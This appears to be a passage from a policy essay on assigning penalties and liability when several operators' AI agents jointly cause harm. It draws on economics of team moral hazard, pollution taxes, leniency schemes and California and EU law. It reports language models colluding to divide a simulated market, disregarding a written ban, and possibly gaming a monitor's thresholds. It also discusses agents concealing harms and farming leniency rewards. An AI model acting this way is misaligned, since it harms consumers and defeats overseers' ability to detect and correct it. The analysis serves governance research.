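Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace, where an employer can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that an outsider can control free-riding by running an unbalanced payment scheme, in which the payments to members do not add up to what the team produced. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that a balanced scheme fails because a member who slacks off keeps the whole benefit of the saved effort but shares the loss in output with everyone else.

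The same reasoning applies to penalties. Let s_i be the part of each extra dollar of harm that operator i has to pay. The operator will weigh the cost of a precaution against only that part, so it takes the right amount of care only if s_i = 1. But if n operators' payments add up to exactly the harm, then:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = 1

When several operators divide the liability for a harm, they cannot each bear all of it. To give every operator the right incentive, the overseer must charge each one for the full harm, so n operators pay n times the harm in total.

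Suppose three operators' agents could together cause a harm of 90, and any one of the operators could prevent it with a precaution costing 40. Society should want one of them to take it, since that would save a net 50.

| Each operator's penalty if the harm occurs | Total penalties | Is the precaution worth taking? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | No, because it costs 10 more than it saves the operator |
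| 90 | 270 | Yes, if the operator expects nobody else to take it |

The condition in the last row matters because one precaution is enough, so each operator would prefer another to pay for it. If the operators cannot coordinate and all reason the same way, each will take the precaution with a probability of one third. For any one operator, the probability that neither of the others acts is then (2/3)², or 4/9. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 4/9 of 90, or 40, which equals the cost of acting. The chance that nobody acts is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, so the full penalty makes the harm much less likely but does not rule it out.

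Operators that can make a binding deal, however, would split the cost of 40 even if they faced penalties of only 30 each, because together they would avoid 90 in penalties. If their penalties totaled 270, they would spend up to 270 to prevent a harm of 90, and might ground useful flights. The right penalty therefore depends on whether the operators cooperate, which the overseer may be unable to see.

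If the overseer knows which operator can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, it should assign that operator the duty to prevent it in advance and charge that operator alone the full 90 if the harm occurs. No operator then waits for another to act, and the total penalty equals the harm.

### Pollution from an unknown farm

Kathleen Segerson applied Holmstrom's idea to farms that pollute a river. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but cannot tell which farm it came from, and the weather also affects it. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a conference version of her 1988 article, proposed that each farm should pay according to the total. If x is the measured pollution and x̄ the target, farm i pays:

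- t_i(x − x̄) + k_i when x is above the target
- t_i(x − x̄) when x is at or below it, which is a negative payment, or subsidy, when x is below

The regulator sets the rate t_i and the fixed penalty k_i for each farm. If each kilogram of pollution does $10 of damage, the regulator could set t_i at $10 and k_i at zero. Every farm then pays $80 when the river carries 8 kilograms too much. A farm that cuts its pollution by a kilogram saves $10, the full value of the improvement, whatever its neighbours do. Economists call this an *ambient tax*, and the Berkeley economist Karp notes that it draws on Holmstrom's work.

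The regulator only has to sample the water, and the farmers can choose the cheapest way to keep it clean. The drone authority could similarly charge both firms for each near miss above a monthly target. The firms would then have a reason to find and fix conflicts between their coordination protocols, which the authority cannot inspect.

Setting the charges is harder than collecting them. Segerson's regulator must estimate the damage, each farm's costs and how each farm's precautions affect the river. A drone authority can estimate how traffic and weather affect near misses, but it has less data to work with when the firms change their software every six hours.

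### Unfairness, insolvency and concealment

A group penalty treats careful and careless operators alike. If the first firm has done everything possible to prevent near misses and the second has done nothing, both pay the same for each one, and both may pay for near misses caused by wind. The careful firm might then leave the town. Segerson accepts that a scheme of pure penalties cannot reward polluters who do more than their share. Her mixed scheme can partly correct this by setting different rates, if the regulator knows which polluters these are.

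Penalties also fail against operators that cannot pay them. A firm with assets of 30 can lose no more than 30, so it has no financial reason to spend 40 on a precaution, however large the fine. The authority could require each firm to deposit 90 or buy insurance before it flies. Insurance protects the victim, but it gives the firm a reason to take precautions only if the insurer checks them and sets the premium accordingly. This insurance may be hard to find. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley are seeking to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks.

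Rasmusen examined balanced contracts, which return all the penalty money to the group and can work if its members dislike risk enough or have enough to lose. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member pays when the team falls short and the others share the proceeds. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone pays except one randomly chosen winner. He proved that the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does, because it exposes each member to the greatest risk. A regulator would struggle to defend fining a drone firm by lottery, but the result shows how extreme a scheme must be to keep total penalties equal to the harm.

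If the total exceeds the harm, someone outside the group has to receive the surplus. Rasmusen notes that a manager who collects the money when a team fails has an interest in its failure. Similarly, an authority that kept the 270 would profit from accidents, so it should pay the victims their 90 and pass the other 180 to general public funds.

Concealment may be the most serious problem for an overseer that can observe little. Each operator saves 90 if the harm stays secret, so the three would together be willing to spend up to 270 to hide it, and none has a reason to report the others. Group penalties therefore suit harms that the overseer can measure for itself, such as collisions, near misses and database overloads. They work poorly for data leaks, because the operators may be the only ones who know.

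### How people respond to group penalties

Economists have tested ambient taxes in many laboratory experiments, often with good results. The results are less consistent when participants differ. Suter, Vossler and Poe (2009), in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms*, compared groups of similar and dissimilar polluters and found some undesirable outcomes. They concluded that the theory needs to better account for strategy and how people feel about each other.

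Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, gives more reason for doubt. Participants in his experiment could contribute to a common fund or keep their money and benefit from others' contributions. Overall, penalising the whole group for one member's free-riding did not make people contribute more. When participants could also punish each other, they cooperated less under group penalties than under individual ones. Chapkovski explains this by arguing that people generally disapprove of collective punishment.

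People decide whether a drone firm cooperates with the authority and shares its logs, so fairness may still matter, even if the firm is less sensitive to it than a volunteer in a laboratory and its routing software is not sensitive to it at all. That is a good reason to use individual penalties wherever the evidence allows, and group penalties only where it does not. A working paper, *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003), examines a gentler approach in which the regulator threatens group penalties to get polluters to take precautions voluntarily.

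### Fines for language models in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether sanctions could stop language models from dividing a market. They used a *Cournot market*, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two goods. The models running the firms could not message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

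The set-up follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which shows why the firms might collude. In that experiment, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total output, and each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete in both goods, the price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,440 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Two drone firms that divide a town into east and west would gain in the same way.

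Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the models tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program checked the public market figures every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. A second program then applied penalties from a published list, rising from a warning to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and then to suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing.

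The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with each of the others, making six pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. The collusion scores in the table run from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
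| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The sanctions reduced the average score for all six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini playing against itself colluded more with the ban than without it. An overseer should therefore give little weight to an operator's assurance that it has told its agents not to collude.

The threat of sanctions was not enough by itself, though. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines and 303 warnings. It had to keep correcting the firms as they drifted towards collusion, so an overseer who copied the design would have to keep imposing sanctions.

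The experiment also does not show why the sanctions worked. Firms in the third condition received a fresh notice every round with their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the notices rather than the fines. The program also penalised the same market features that the researchers used to score collusion, so the models may have learned to keep their scores low rather than to compete. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could game fixed thresholds.

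A simulated market cannot show how real firms would respond. The researchers knew demand and each firm's costs, so they could calculate what honest competition would look like, whereas the drone authority would have to guess. The simulated firms could not hide sales, challenge a fine in court, leave the market or return under a new name. With only two firms, suspending one gave the other a monopoly. The penalties also fell on individual firms whose output was fully visible. The experiment supports acting on a joint pattern without proof of an agreement, but it does not test group penalties for harm that nobody can trace to a single agent.

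Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also state how large a penalty has to be. If Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, p the chance of a sanction and S its expected cost, then it is enough that:

pS ≥ Δπ

Suppose dividing the town earns each drone firm an extra $1,000 a day, and the authority has a 60 per cent chance of proving it after 100 days. To offset the expected gain, each firm's penalty must be at least $100,000 divided by 0.6, or about $167,000.

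### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities raise the chance of detection by offering leniency to the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues give the example of Europe's truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Each member knows that another could confess first, so all of them have a reason to confess early.

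Idowu and colleagues suggest similar schemes for AI agents. The first agent to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and agents that reported later would get less leniency. A platform could also pay bounties to agents that report suspicious behaviour, or run separate agents that only watch the others or that disturb the market to see whether a pattern persists. Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee that guarantees the revenue of whichever pricing program first cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate. In theory the guarantee costs nothing, because it makes every program cut its price at once.

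Idowu and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in these schemes. An agent may file false reports against a competitor, and checking reports may take more resources than they are worth. Agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that has learned to keep prices high may not identify its behavior as collusion, and so would have nothing to confess. Sanctions also do little to deter an agent if its operator can replace it with a slightly altered copy.

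Offering leniency to operators avoids some of this. A firm has assets and a lasting identity, and its staff can search its logs for patterns that the agents would not recognise. But leniency weakens the incentive to prevent harm. In the example with three operators, a firm with a one-in-three chance of reporting first expects to pay 60 of its penalty of 90, which is still more than the precaution costs. A firm that is 80 per cent sure of being first expects to pay only 18 and will skip the precaution. The authority should therefore offer full immunity for revealing secret agreements, and at most a discount for reporting accidents.

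An overseer can also make collusion harder to sustain. Idowu and colleagues suggest admitting new competitors, delaying the information that agents receive about each other and mixing agents built on different models. They cite a study in which mixing models reduced collusion, but in the Cournot experiment the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the others. Delaying information works for prices, but it would be dangerous for drones that need to know each other's positions.

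### The law in California and the European Union

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Srinivasan, it prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that their system caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was at fault. If agents from three companies were involved, each company can therefore still blame the other two.

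Srinivasan argues that existing doctrines do not settle the matter. The law on product components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts, but an AI agent may choose its helpers as it works. An employer's liability depends on having authorised the work, and nobody may have authorised the whole chain. She suggests that legislators choose a rule for dividing responsibility and offers three candidates, which would apply to the harm of 90 as follows.

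| Rule | Who pays | Effect on the precaution costing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fault | Each company pays according to its fault | Depends on evidence that may not exist. A court that falls back on equal shares charges 30 each, and nobody takes the precaution |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect all 90 from any company, which can then claim from the others | Protects the victim if one company is insolvent, but companies that expect to share equally still face only 30 each |
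| Presumption against the developer of the agent that coordinated the others | That developer pays 90 unless it proves that another was responsible | The developer will take the precaution, if it is able to |

The last rule gives the best incentive when one agent clearly directs the others. It would not help with the two drone fleets, which have no common coordinator, or with a group like OpenAI's agents in July 2026, whose main coordinators changed within days.

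In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on this duty for assuming that one system causes one event. They cite the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash as counterexamples. They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report an incident.

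The criticism of the draft is fair, but the Act is somewhat broader. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, so a provider may have to report its part in a joint accident. Those harms include death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. Higher petrol prices would probably not qualify, and guidance could not change that because it cannot add to the law.

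When Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote in January 2026, the guidance was due to take effect that August. In July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 concerns those systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

An infrastructure owner or local authority can act now. The drone authority could require both firms, as a condition of access, to report every encounter closer than 50 metres, whatever they believe caused it. It could then compare the reports with its own position data and penalise a firm that leaves out an encounter.

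### Identifying agents and their operators

An overseer must be able to identify an operator before charging it. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which calls for standard agent identifiers and registries of models. It also recommends joint testing of agents, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and better incident reporting. To encourage responsible behaviour, it suggests using liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set for suppliers. The memo drew on a Paris workshop of 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*.

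A useful identifier would name the operator, the software version and, for a helper agent, the agent that created it. The operator would sign the identifier with a cryptographic key so that others could not copy it, and a service could refuse requests without an identifier. Srinivasan combines identifiers with compulsory records of every handover, because even perfect logs are of little use if nobody knows who was behind each agent. She notes that no law yet requires companies to use either.

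The identifier should link to the operator's record. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a sanctioned model by 1 per cent and present it as a new one. If fines and breaches stay on the operator's record, renaming the agent does not remove them. The operator could still set up a new company, so the authority would also need to check who owns it.

Identifiers are easiest to introduce where operators already share a framework, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance. The 41st drone would have no identifier, which would show that it didn't belong to the group. But identifiers help only when records are missing. In the database example, the owner could identify all 40 agents and their operators and still find that no single agent changed the outcome.

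### Whether the group itself can be liable

The philosopher Christian List has argued that some groups are agents in their own right. In an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he says that such a group must have a representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not.

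List's interest is partly practical. A company can do harm even though no employee, manager or director is individually to blame, which leaves what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. The law fills this gap by making the company itself pay. List sees companies as a template for dealing with harm that nobody can trace to a person, though he does not claim that everything about them carries over to AI.

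The two drone fleets together would probably fail his test, because they share traffic information but pursue separate goals for two firms. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are harder to judge. They pooled what they had learned, divided up the work and attacked a common target. But most were trying to pass their own tests, some fought over shared systems, and the group had no settled way of choosing shared goals.

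Even a group that passed the test would be hard to sanction, as List recognises. A court can take a company's assets, but a group of AI agents normally has none, and its operators can dissolve it in seconds and start another. Making the group liable instead of its operators could let them keep the profits and leave the losses with a group that cannot pay. This is a strong argument for holding operators responsible even without proof that any of them was at fault. They chose to release the agents, they earn money from them, and they can buy insurance.

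The argument for holding only the operators liable is weaker where each one's contribution is tiny or where some of them are unknown. The authority could then require everyone who joins the group to pay into a common fund, which would compensate victims whether or not the group counts as an agent. In the example, three operators might pay in 30 each to cover a harm of 90. The victim would be fully compensated, but each operator would again lose only 30 if the harm occurred, so none would spend 40 to prevent it. Making the group liable as a legal person would have the same problem, because its members would still share the loss. To give operators a reason to prevent the harm, the authority would have to charge each one more than its share or give one of them the duty to act.
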